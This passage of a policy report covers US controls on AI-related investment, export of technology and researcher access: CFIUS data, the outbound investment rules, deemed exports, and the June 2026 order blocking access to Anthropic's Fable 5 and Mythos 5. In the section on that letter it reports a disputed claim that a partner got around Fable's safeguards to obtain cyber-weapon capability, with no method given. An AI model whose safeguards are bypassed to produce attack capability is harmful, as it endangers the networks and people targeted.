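| Cleared with a mitigation agreement or order | 15 |
| Withdrawn and filed again | 51 |
| Withdrawn and abandoned over security concerns or proposed conditions | 7 |
| Withdrawn and abandoned for commercial reasons | 3 |
| Prohibited by the President | 2 |

The rows overlap because parties can withdraw a notice after it goes to investigation. Presidents issued only nine decisions on the 2,263 notices filed between 2016 and 2025, but parties withdrew 536 notices during an investigation. Although many of those parties filed again, a company that expects a refusal has good reason to give up before the President announces one publicly. The number of presidential decisions therefore understates CFIUS's influence.

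Investors from China, including Hong Kong, submitted 33 notices to CFIUS in 2025, more than investors from any other country. This total counts a deal again if the parties withdrew and refiled it. When CFIUS counted each deal only once, Japan, the UAE and Canada ranked highest.

Chinese investors accounted for 38 notices and declarations, and eight of these (21%) involved American companies with critical technology, compared with 48% across all countries. Chinese investors may be avoiding these companies because they expect a refusal, or American founders may be turning them down. CFIUS does not publish a separate figure for AI companies, and many such companies may have no listed technology.

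CFIUS also looks for deals that were not reported to it, using tips, news reports, commercial databases and intelligence. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. Many of the thousands were probably harmless or outside its powers. But a small investment in a private startup may leave little public trace, so CFIUS is most likely to miss the kind of stake the 2018 law was meant to cover.

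### Whether the 2018 law reduced Chinese investment

A pilot programme under the law required declarations for certain critical technology deals from 10 November 2018, according to the US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020). That made 2019 the first full year in which a Chinese venture investor could face mandatory filing. The full rules on minority stakes followed in February 2020.

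Rhodium Group estimates that Chinese venture investment in the United States fell by 45% between 2018 and 2019. The law probably does not explain the whole decline, because American venture investment in China, which the law did not restrict, fell by about 74% over the same period. The trade war and a weaker Chinese venture market probably reduced investment in both directions. The comparison cannot isolate the law's effect, because the two markets differed in other ways.

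CFIUS's own records offer some support for the same conclusion but do not settle the question. According to its earlier annual reports, Chinese investors submitted 55 notices in 2018, 25 in 2019, 17 in 2020 and 44 in 2021. The pandemic partly explains the low figure for 2020. Filings are also a poor measure of investment after a change in the law, because new rules can discourage deals while making investors report more of those that remain.

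American startups raised more than $130 billion in both 2018 and 2019, according to PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association, so the $2.1 billion fall in Chinese investment was less than 2% of the total. The loss could have been much more serious for a robotics or chip startup that needed a Chinese investor's manufacturing contacts as well as its money. Other startups may have replaced Chinese investors with American ones and lost no funding.

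A better test would compare startups that develop listed technologies with similar startups that do not, before and after the law took effect. If Chinese investment fell more in the first group, the law would be a likely cause. Researchers would then have to check whether those startups raised less money overall or replaced Chinese investors with others. The comparison could still understate the law's effect, because founders with unlisted technology might also refuse Chinese money for fear that it would complicate a later sale.

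Delay is probably a greater deterrent than the cost of filing. A declaration is free, and the fee for a full notice on an investment of $5 million to $50 million is $7,500. But a startup about to run out of money may not be able to wait several months for an answer. If another investor can pay next week, the founder may turn down a Chinese offer that would have been approved, and the deal will never appear in CFIUS's figures.

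## US limits on investing in Chinese AI

CFIUS reviews foreign investment in American companies but has no power over American investment in China. Since 2 January 2025 a separate US Treasury scheme, the Outbound Investment Security Program, has banned some American investments in Chinese chip, quantum computing and AI companies and required investors to report certain others.

### What investors bring besides money

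China has large state funds and rich technology companies, so a promising AI startup there can usually find money without American investors. The US government's case for the rules therefore depends heavily on the help that comes with an investment. President Biden's August 2023 executive order, which is the basis for the rules, calls this help "intangible benefits" and lists higher standing, management help, contacts with investors and talented people, access to markets and easier access to further funding. The Treasury said it had focused on deals likely to convey "both capital and intangible benefits", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026).

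Research on American startups suggests that this help is valuable. *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?* (Hsu, 2004) studied founders who had offers from several venture firms. They were about three times as likely to accept an offer from a firm with a high reputation, and they sold it shares at a 10 to 14% discount. *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, 2016) studied new airline routes that shortened the trip between investors and startups they already partly owned. The startups then produced about 3% more patents and were more likely to go public. The investors had already put in their money, so easier contact with them probably explains these gains.

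A good Chinese investor might give a startup the same help as an American one, so neither study shows that Chinese startups need American investors. Sequoia announced in 2023 that it would separate from its Chinese arm, now called HSG. The partners there kept their experience and contacts, and HSG has backed Moonshot AI and Manus. Some of the benefits that worried American officials had thus passed to a Chinese firm before the rules took effect. DeepSeek developed the models that made it famous without venture investors, using money from its founder's hedge fund.

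American investors were a large presence in Chinese AI before the chip controls. *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies* (2023), by Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts 167 American investors in 401 deals between 2015 and 2021, about 17% of all investments in Chinese AI companies. These deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37% of the total raised by Chinese AI companies, but that includes money from other investors in the same rounds. About nine in ten were venture deals, in which investors tend to be most closely involved. The count doesn't measure how much help each investor gave, and it ends three years before the Treasury's rules began.

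Any useful help American investors give includes little knowledge of how to train a model. A venture capitalist can introduce a startup to an experienced engineer but usually cannot fix a failing training run. The know-how would come from the engineer, whom the startup could also find through a recruiter. The risk of passing on know-how is greater when the investor is a technology company, such as Intel or Qualcomm, which both had venture arms that invested in Chinese AI.

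Money may also matter more than the theory implies, since it pays for chips and salaries. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) quotes Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, as saying that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". If so, the current exemption for publicly traded shares is hard to defend. The Chinese model developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and an American fund can buy their shares. Such a fund gives the companies no advice, but demand for the shares helps them raise money and pay researchers in stock.

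### Who must comply, and which deals count

The US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, the regulation now in force, applies to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. An American parent company must report certain deals by the foreign companies it controls and take all reasonable steps to prevent deals that it could not legally make itself. An American who works for a foreign fund must not knowingly direct a deal that would be illegal for an American investor.

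The rules cover purchases of shares, debt that can turn into shares, and loans that give the lender rights like those of a shareholder. They also cover joint ventures, new operations in China and some stakes in foreign funds. Investors in a fund are exempt if they commit no more than $2 million or get certain assurances about how the fund will use their money.

Investors must find out what the Chinese company does and decide for themselves whether the rules apply, because the Treasury, unlike CFIUS, does not approve or refuse individual deals. If a deal is only notifiable, they can complete it first and report it within 30 days. The Treasury can order an investor to sell a stake that the rules prohibit.

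The current rules classify Chinese companies by the purpose of their AI systems and the amount of computing used to train them. A company falls into a row of the table if it meets any one of the conditions in that row.

| Treatment | Uses of the system | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Designed only for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use, or the developer intends such use | More than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ with mainly biological sequence data |
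| Notification | Designed for one of those uses without meeting the conditions for a ban, or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics or controlling robots | More than 10²³ operations |
| No restriction | Other uses | 10²³ operations or fewer |

The compute threshold for a ban was too high to cover models from the most efficient Chinese developers. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights a model uses for each token, times the number of tokens it learns from. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion weights per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, used about 3.0 × 10²⁴ by the same method. On compute alone, an American could have bought a stake in either developer and would only have had to report it.

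A developer that achieves more with less compute is at least as important a competitor as one that needs more chips. The chip controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to become more efficient, and under these compute thresholds greater efficiency can move US investment in a company from banned to notifiable.

### About 100 notifications and one fine

The US Treasury received about 100 notifications in roughly the first 21 months of its outbound investment programme, according to its October 2026 proposal, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). They came from venture firms, asset managers, investment banks, entrepreneurs and individual investors. This is fewer than five a month for chips and AI together, and about a sixth of the rate at which CFIUS received filings in 2025.

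The small number of notifications could mean that the rules discouraged investment, but American venture investment in China had already fallen far below its 2018 peak before the rules took effect. Some investors may also have used exemptions or failed to report. Banned deals should not appear in the count, because investors are supposed to abandon them. Measuring the programme's effect would require an estimate of how many deals Americans would have made without it, which the notifications do not provide.

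The Treasury has announced one penalty. Amidi, the American parent of the startup accelerator Plug and Play, controlled a Chinese fund that invested about $92,478 in the Shanghai robotics company Noematrix in April 2025. Amidi did not report the deal, and the Treasury fined it $200,000, more than twice the investment, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). The Treasury found the deal through its own monitoring. It imposed the fine in July 2026 and announced it on 7 October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026).

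The Amidi case fits the theory of intangible benefits unusually well. An accelerator helps startups meet large customers and investors, which could be worth far more to a robotics company than $92,000. The rules allowed the investment, and Amidi broke them only by failing to report it. Reporting it would not have stopped Plug and Play from helping Noematrix.

### The October 2026 proposal

Congress gave the programme a firmer legal basis in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), which applies for seven years. The Treasury proposed rules to implement it on 22 October 2026. Comments close on 7 December, and the Act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. The current rules remain in force until the new ones take effect, and the new ones would not apply to earlier deals, according to *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech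 and AI Prohibitions* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. Wiley also notes that the proposal adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries covered.

For AI, the main change is a ban on investing in any Chinese company that develops a "super intelligence system". The system need not be especially capable, because the proposal uses the new name that President Trump gave AI in an executive order in September. *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ban would cover some AI deals that investors now only have to report. Amidi's investment in Noematrix, which was one such deal, would therefore be illegal if made under the new rules. The proposed exemption for small investments would not apply, because it stops at $50,000.

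Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) explains that the Treasury would drop the compute thresholds because AI is changing too fast for one number to identify advanced models. The new definition would cover almost anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones. It would close the gap that the thresholds leave for efficient developers such as DeepSeek, but it would also treat a company that makes warehouse robots the same as one that trains frontier models.

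The proposal would make it harder for a startup to leave the programme by moving abroad. The current rules generally cover a foreign company if it has its legal home, headquarters or principal place of business in China, or if Chinese owners hold at least half of it. The proposal would also cover a company if a Chinese government body, company, citizen or permanent resident can direct its management "by contract, or otherwise". The rules could therefore cover a Singaporean startup run by a Chinese founder who owns only 20% of it. A company's principal place of business would also include wherever it carries out its main activities, even if its formal headquarters are elsewhere. Rhodium Group thinks this is meant to prevent a repeat of the uncertainty over Benchmark's investment in Manus.

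The Act also narrows the test for whether a company outside China counts as Chinese. Under the current rules, it can count as Chinese if its Chinese holdings provide more than half of its revenue or profit, or account for more than half of its spending. Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025) notes that the Act replaces these financial measures with ownership. A Japanese company that earns most of its money from an AI subsidiary in Shanghai might therefore fall outside the rules, although the subsidiary would not.

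American executives at foreign companies must already stay out of deals that the rules would ban for an American investor. Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* points out that the Act extends this provision to notifiable deals, and the proposal would require executives to report any such deal they knowingly direct. For AI, the wider ban would have a greater effect than the reporting duty. An American partner at a London fund can currently lead an investment in a small Chinese chatbot company, but would have to step aside under the proposal. The fund could still invest, so the startup would get the money without that partner's help. That outcome is close to what the theory of intangible benefits recommends.

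### Labs, joint ventures, hiring and licences

Unlike CFIUS, which generally cannot stop Chinese companies from building new labs in the US, the outbound rules can stop an American company from building a lab in China. They cover buying, leasing or developing operations and assets there if the investor knows that the project will create a Chinese business doing restricted work. An American company's own Chinese subsidiary counts as such a business, so the company may not, for example, set up a new Beijing lab to train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations, even if it owns the whole lab.

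The COINS Act keeps this provision. According to JD Supra's *FY 2026 NDAA Includes New Statutory Framework for Outbound Investment Restrictions*, the provision applies to new projects intended to create a covered company or bring a Chinese company into prohibited or notifiable technology. Combined with the proposed ban on AI systems, it would prevent American companies from opening most new AI development labs in China.

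American companies have more freedom to fund their existing Chinese labs. A parent company can pay for its Chinese subsidiary's unrestricted work, and for restricted work that the subsidiary was already doing before 2 January 2025. Microsoft can therefore keep funding its Beijing lab's established projects, but it could not rely on this exemption for a new kind of restricted work. Latham & Watkins lists transfers within a company among the exceptions that the Act retains. Companies will need to check whether the final rule keeps the 2025 cut-off or sets a later one, because the proposed ban would cover AI work that is unrestricted today.

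The exemption concerns money and assets. The outbound rules do not limit what a Microsoft researcher in Seattle tells a colleague in Beijing, and an established lab can keep receiving new know-how from its parent.

The outbound rules cover joint ventures with Chinese partners, even in a third country such as Malaysia, if the American company knows that the venture will do restricted work. An ordinary licence is not an investment, because the licensor acquires no stake. An American company could therefore license training code to a Chinese developer for a fee, although export controls might apply to the code. If it took payment in the developer's shares, the outbound rules could apply.

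The rules also don't cover hiring. An American company can recruit a Chinese researcher, and an American researcher can take a job at a Chinese AI company. The current regulation and the Act allow an American employee to receive shares as pay. An American researcher could therefore join a Chinese model developer and own part of it, and would bring far more know-how than most investors. The same person could not buy those shares privately if the developer fell under the ban.

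| What the American company or person does | Current rules | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a new AI lab in China | Ban, notification or no restriction, depending on the lab's work | Ban if the lab will develop any AI system |
| Funds an existing Chinese subsidiary | Exempt for unrestricted work and for restricted work begun before 2 January 2025 | Exemption for transfers within a company, with limits that depend on the final rule |
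| Forms a joint venture with a Chinese partner | Same tests as for a new lab | Ban if the venture will develop any AI system |
| Hires a researcher or takes a job | Not an investment | Not an investment |
| Licenses technology for a fee | Not an investment | Not an investment |

The Treasury's proposed COINS Act restrictions would ban many investments in Chinese biotechnology but not the licensing deals through which large drug companies obtain Chinese medicines, according to Liu (2026), in *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions*. AI companies could use the same gap to license code and methods.

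### Objections to the rules

American business groups worry that foreign competitors will take the opportunities American firms give up in China. The Congressional Research Service notes that other major economies lack similar programmes. If a French fund can invest where an American one cannot, a ban may cost American investors money without depriving the startup of much help, since the French fund might know the same engineers and customers.

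The Treasury answered concerns about the current rules partly by keeping them narrow, "to avoid unintended impacts in broader sectors". That answer would hardly apply to a ban on investment in any Chinese AI developer. The COINS Act also directs the government to encourage other countries to adopt similar rules, and Rhodium Group expects the US government to use trade agreements to press its partners to do so. Until they act, the strength of this objection depends on how much American investors offer that others do not. The evidence for intangible benefits is also weakest on this point.

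Critics also complain that investors may not be able to tell what the proposal covers. The present thresholds are crude, but they exclude many ordinary companies. A Chinese retailer that adapts an open model to answer customers' questions would usually fall below them. Once the thresholds are removed, Americans' right to invest in that retailer could depend on whether adapting someone else's model counts as developing an AI system. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) predicts greater compliance obligations for investors, funds and banks with business in China.

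The Treasury has published answers to more than 50 common questions about the current programme. According to Latham & Watkins, the COINS Act also lets it give investors confidential, non-binding feedback or publish anonymised guidance. The Act allows, but does not require, the department to create a public database of restricted companies. This would help small funds that cannot afford to investigate every startup's owners and products, though a new company could raise money before officials added it. The programme may have the staff for this work. Clifford Chance reports that Congress authorised $150 million a year for two years, compared with about $45 million for CFIUS in fiscal year 2025.

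On 24 October China's Commerce Ministry urged the United States to drop the proposal, saying it could damage economic ties, and signalled possible countermeasures, according to The News International's *China calls on US to drop proposed expansion of outbound investment restrictions* (2026). American officials have long complained that China makes foreign companies transfer technology and produce locally in return for access to its market. A ban on new ventures could give an American company a reason to refuse such a demand, but it would also stop the company from accepting terms it considered worthwhile.

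## Deemed exports: when sharing knowledge with a foreign colleague needs a licence

The outbound investment rules don't cover conversations between colleagues, but export controls can. If an engineer in California explains controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in the same office, US law treats the explanation as an export to China, known as a deemed export. AI developers rarely had to worry about this because general training methods are not on the control list. But in June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to stop foreign citizens, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using two of Anthropic's models.

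### How a conversation becomes an export

US export rules cover technology as well as goods and software. Technology means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as a drawing, a file or a spoken instruction. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the dual-use rules, a company makes a deemed export when it releases technology or source code (the text that programmers write) to a foreign person in the United States. It can do this by letting the person inspect something that reveals the technology, or by sharing it in speech or writing. Releasing object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, does not count as a deemed export.

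A controlled file has not been released to a foreign colleague who could open it but never does. BIS explained this in 2016, adding that a brief look at an item may not be a release either, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* But an engineer who shares a password, knowing the recipient will use it to read controlled files, needs the same permission as for sharing the files themselves.

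The rule also applies to American technology abroad. If a company's lab in Zurich shares controlled technology with an Indian engineer there, the law generally treats this as a "deemed reexport" to India. A company with research centres in several countries therefore has to check the nationality of its staff as well as the location of its offices.

New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* explains that employers petitioning for certain work visas must certify, before a recruit arrives, whether they will need a licence to share technology with that person.

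### Which nationality counts

A deemed export is treated as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, regardless of where they were born. The table applies this rule to five people who work in California.

| Person | Country to which sharing technology counts as an export |
|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | China |
| Born in China, later became a Canadian citizen | Canada |
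| Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of Singapore | Singapore |
| Canadian citizen who later became a permanent resident of China | China |
| Chinese citizen with US permanent residency | None, because the rule does not apply |

The rules for weapons are stricter because they count every country where a person has held citizenship or holds permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. Under the dual-use rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security considers a person's family, professional, financial and employment ties only if their status is uncertain, for example because of possible links to a missile programme, according to *Deemed exports*, the bureau's guidance for employers.

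The rule does not cover US permanent residents because the regulations do not define them as foreign persons. This is probably because someone on a temporary visa may take what they learn back to their home country, while a permanent resident has settled in the United States. But a permanent resident can move to Shanghai, and Sheehan and Zhuang's results suggest that many people on temporary visas stay.

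A permanent resident who moves to Shanghai still needs a licence to take controlled designs there or explain them to new colleagues, since both are ordinary exports. BIS would have little chance of finding out about such a conversation.

Employers can also apply the rule too widely. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a US Justice Department case over its export compliance checks. The department said the company had discriminated against non-citizens, partly by demanding foreign passports from permanent residents who did not need to show them.

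### Published information and fundamental research

Information that anyone can get is outside the export rules. A company can make information public by publishing it in a journal, presenting it at an open conference or posting it on a public website. It can also send a manuscript to co-authors, reviewers or conference organisers without a licence, provided it intends to make the work public if accepted. Exceptions include some encryption software and files for making guns.

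A separate exclusion covers fundamental research, which is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, as long as they have not accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons. A Chinese doctoral student at Stanford can therefore take part in such research without a licence. The exclusion covers the project's results but not all the information brought into it. If a chip company lends the laboratory a secret design, the university may need a licence to show it to the student.

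These exclusions help universities much more than frontier AI developers. Once a company decides to keep a result to itself, the result becomes subject to the export rules. OpenAI, for example, could not claim the fundamental research exclusion for an internal training method it never meant to publish. In most cases it does not need the exclusion, because the rules require a licence for only some of the technology they cover.

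### A training method and a chip design

Suppose an American engineer tells a Chinese colleague on a work visa that their company gets better models by saving its cleanest data for the last part of training. Because the company has never published this, the advice is probably subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), but no entry on the control list describes it. BIS calls such unlisted items EAR99. They seldom need a licence unless they are going to an embargoed country, a restricted recipient or a prohibited use such as a missile programme, so the engineer can normally explain the method in full.

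Later that day the engineer opens the design files for an AI chip the company is developing. The control list covers technology for developing advanced AI chips, as AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) shows, so the company has to check which entry applies before it shares the files. BIS exempted deemed exports from some of the chip controls it added after October 2022, but older controls on the design of high-performance processors still apply to such exports. If one of those older controls covers the files, the company needs a licence.

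The advice about data might be worth more to a Chinese developer, which could try it the next day but would need an advanced factory to make the chip.

BIS could in principle add training methods to the list. It would have to describe them precisely enough for an engineer to know which remarks need a licence, and update the description as methods change. Even then, the control would stop applying to a method once somebody published it.

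### The control on model weights

BIS came closest to controlling what is on an AI developer's computers when it listed model weights in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Weights are much easier to define than methods, because a file either contains them or doesn't. The rule would have required a licence to send the weights of the largest closed models to any country. According to National Law Review, BIS would have presumed approval of applications for close allies and denial for everyone else.

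The rule had several exclusions that kept it from controlling what rivals already had. It did not apply to open models, or to closed models that used less training compute than a developer would need to match the best open one. Perkins Coie explains that a closed model built on an open one was covered only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. For a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations in all, that meant more than 5 × 10²⁵ operations of extra training. The rule could also reach weights that a foreign company trained abroad on controlled American chips.

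BIS deliberately exempted most lab staff from the control. Companies based in the United States or one of 18 close allies could give permanent employees access to the weights without a deemed-export licence. Under this wording, a Chinese citizen with a permanent job at an American developer could have kept working on its most valuable model. BIS aimed the control at weights leaving the company and accepted the risk that an employee might take them.

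No company ever had to comply with the rule, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, that it would not enforce it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found a year later that the rule was still legally in force, though many lawyers have since written as if the department repealed it on the day of the announcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally removed it on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about chips and foreign data centres.

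Without that entry, weights are normally treated like the training method in the example, so an American developer can show them to a Chinese employee without a licence unless some other restriction applies. The developer's main protection against losing the weights is its own security.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department showed that it did not need a list entry to restrict a model. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter about Fable 5, a model it had released to the public, and the related Mythos 5. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). He gave no reason for the order.

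Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It lets BIS tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for something that did not need one before. The Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

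According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and a power to require licences where an item might reach foreign military intelligence. The military intelligence regulation names particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied equally to people in other countries, such as a nurse in Norway.

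Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign customers from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order also covered its foreign employees.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and obtain something with the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow, had exposed only minor, previously known software flaws, and gave users only what they could get from other public models. The technical evidence is not public, so outsiders cannot tell who was right.

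Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked for that evidence within a week. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether Lutnick had followed the consultation process that Congress requires for emerging technologies, and whether the department had tested rival models against the same standard.

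On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The letter did not mention an exemption for Fable 5, so on paper Anthropic's foreign researchers could work with Mythos 5 but not with the model the company had sold to the public. In the letter, Lutnick also reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, and Anthropic restored access to Fable.

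### Whether using a model is an export

Most of the people who lost access could never see how the models worked. A customer types a question and gets an answer, while the weights and code stay on Anthropic's computers. Harvard Law Review argues that this kind of access is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology.

BIS's record supports that view. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it treated remote use of software as outside export controls if the customer received no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent the letter. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

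Harvard Law Review also compares chatbots to object code. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. Customers can likewise copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a chatbot count as a release. But the comparison helps only with foreigners inside the United States, because sending controlled object code abroad is still an export.

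The government has a better argument for controlling what the model writes. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and a working plan for a cyberattack might qualify. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this arguably brings some of a model's answers under export controls. That would justify blocking those answers, or perhaps the whole model if its filters could not stop them, but it would not by itself explain why a foreign customer needed a licence for a harmless task such as translating a recipe.

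The legal position is different for staff who can access the weights. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, says export controls apply most clearly to weights, because weights are the technology itself. The order therefore had its strongest legal basis when applied to Anthropic's researchers, who were also among the people the company would need to repair the safeguards.

A court may never settle the dispute over this letter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later.

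### Sorting people by passport

A company usually knows the nationality of its staff, because it has to check their right to work, but it seldom knows the nationality of its customers. To keep Fable available only to Americans, Anthropic would have had to collect proof of citizenship or permanent residency from a huge number of people, and then stop them from sharing their accounts.

The order's scope was also odd given its apparent purpose. It shut out a British security researcher who was using the model to find flaws in hospital software, but not a US citizen who wanted to sell attack code to China. CEPA, a Washington think tank, complained that the cut-off had hurt people defending computer networks and angered Europeans.

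Within two weeks Lutnick had stopped using nationality as the test for access to Mythos 5. Approved organisations could let their foreign staff use it, so access depended on a person's employer. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 similarly on 26 June, to a short list of partners whose names it had shared with the government. This approach is easier to run because officials can examine a few dozen organisations and leave each to supervise its own people, but it only works for a model with few users.

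### What visa limits and investigations did to research

The June order lasted 18 days, too short a time to measure its effect on where researchers choose to work. Longer-lasting limits on skilled migrants and scientists provide better evidence.

The annual limit on new H-1B visas, the main US visa for skilled workers, fell from 195,000 to 65,000 for 2004. Britta Glennon, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, studied how such limits affected American multinationals in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, first published in 2020. Using visa records and government data on companies' foreign operations, she found that employment abroad grew about 27% more at companies that had relied heavily on the visas than at companies that had not. She also used later years in which the government gave out visas by lottery, so that chance partly decided which companies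 could not get enough.

Glennon estimates that companies hired about 0.4 people abroad for each H-1B visa they failed to get, or about 0.9 if they already had extensive foreign operations. Much of the growth in foreign hiring was in China, India and Canada. Heston and Zwetsloot also found signs that immigration limits push American companies to open AI labs abroad. However, an American developer with no foreign offices would find it harder to respond this way, and most H-1B workers in Glennon's study were not doing anything like frontier research.

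Other research covers the pressure on Chinese scientists after 2018. In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to charges against university researchers, often for failing to disclose Chinese funding or posts. Several of those cases collapsed, and the department ended the programme in February 2022. The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, ran its own investigations over the same period.

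*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used CVs and publication records to compare ethnically Chinese researchers with others as US-China relations worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. More went to other English-speaking countries instead. The output of ethnically Chinese scientists already in the United States fell by 2% to 6%. The paper found no similar loss for researchers in China, even though they began to cite American work less.

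In a 2024 paper on the medical investigations, Jia, Roberts and colleagues followed more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021. They compared those who had worked with Chinese colleagues with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After 2018 the first group became less productive relative to the second, and the gap was larger when the researchers took account of citations. The comparison is a good one because both groups depended on international work, but the pandemic remains a problem because it may have disrupted work with China more than work with Europe.

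Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. About 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, and most people who think about leaving a country never do.

These papers measure the combined effect of the China Initiative, the trade war, visa limits and hostility during the pandemic, so they cannot isolate the effect of the China Initiative. They also deal mainly with universities. An AI company can offer a researcher several times a professor's salary, which might outweigh the researcher's unease. Still, the effects all point towards fewer Chinese researchers coming to the United States or doing their best work there, and Carnegie's count of conference authors shows more of them staying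 in China.

### The security case, and vetting people one by one

None of this research estimates what the restrictions prevented. Prevented thefts don't appear in publication records, so the restrictions' harms are much easier to measure than their benefits. Theft is still a real danger. Linwei Ding, the engineer convicted in January 2026, copied Google's files while working there lawfully. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work, and officials can pressure researchers through relatives at home. One person with access to a developer's model weights could give away a model that cost billions of dollars to train.

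Nationality is some evidence of that risk, but weak evidence about any one person. Suppose a developer employs 1,000 foreign researchers and two of them would pass secrets to a government. Banning all of them would remove the two spies and 998 innocent people. A vetting process that caught both spies and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would remove about 50 innocent people. That is far better than a ban, but most of the people flagged would still be innocent, and a real process would also miss some spies.

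In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue that such risk-based checks would let American labs keep recruiting the world's best researchers while protecting national security. Under BIS's guidance, officials already do a limited version of this when a person's nationality is unclear, looking at family, finances and past employers. A lab could run similar checks on everyone with access to its model weights, including Americans. This would flag citizens with large debts or secret second jobs, whom the deemed-export rule doesn't cover. It would also reduce the chance of a discrimination claim like the one against General Motors.

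Companies are badly placed to do all of this themselves. They can check a CV, but only a government is likely to know that a recruit's former supervisor works for an intelligence agency. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the US government should treat the security of frontier labs as its own responsibility instead of a private business decision. But a researcher with offers from London and San Francisco may not wait months for a government vetting decision, and officials would have an incentive to refuse because they would be blamed for approving a spy but not for losing a recruit.

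Labs can reduce the risk by giving fewer people access, which doesn't require judging anyone's loyalty. Nevo and colleagues recommended this in a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights, along with programmes to detect insiders who misuse their access. A researcher can often test an idea on a large model without being able to copy the model, but tacit knowledge is harder to restrict.

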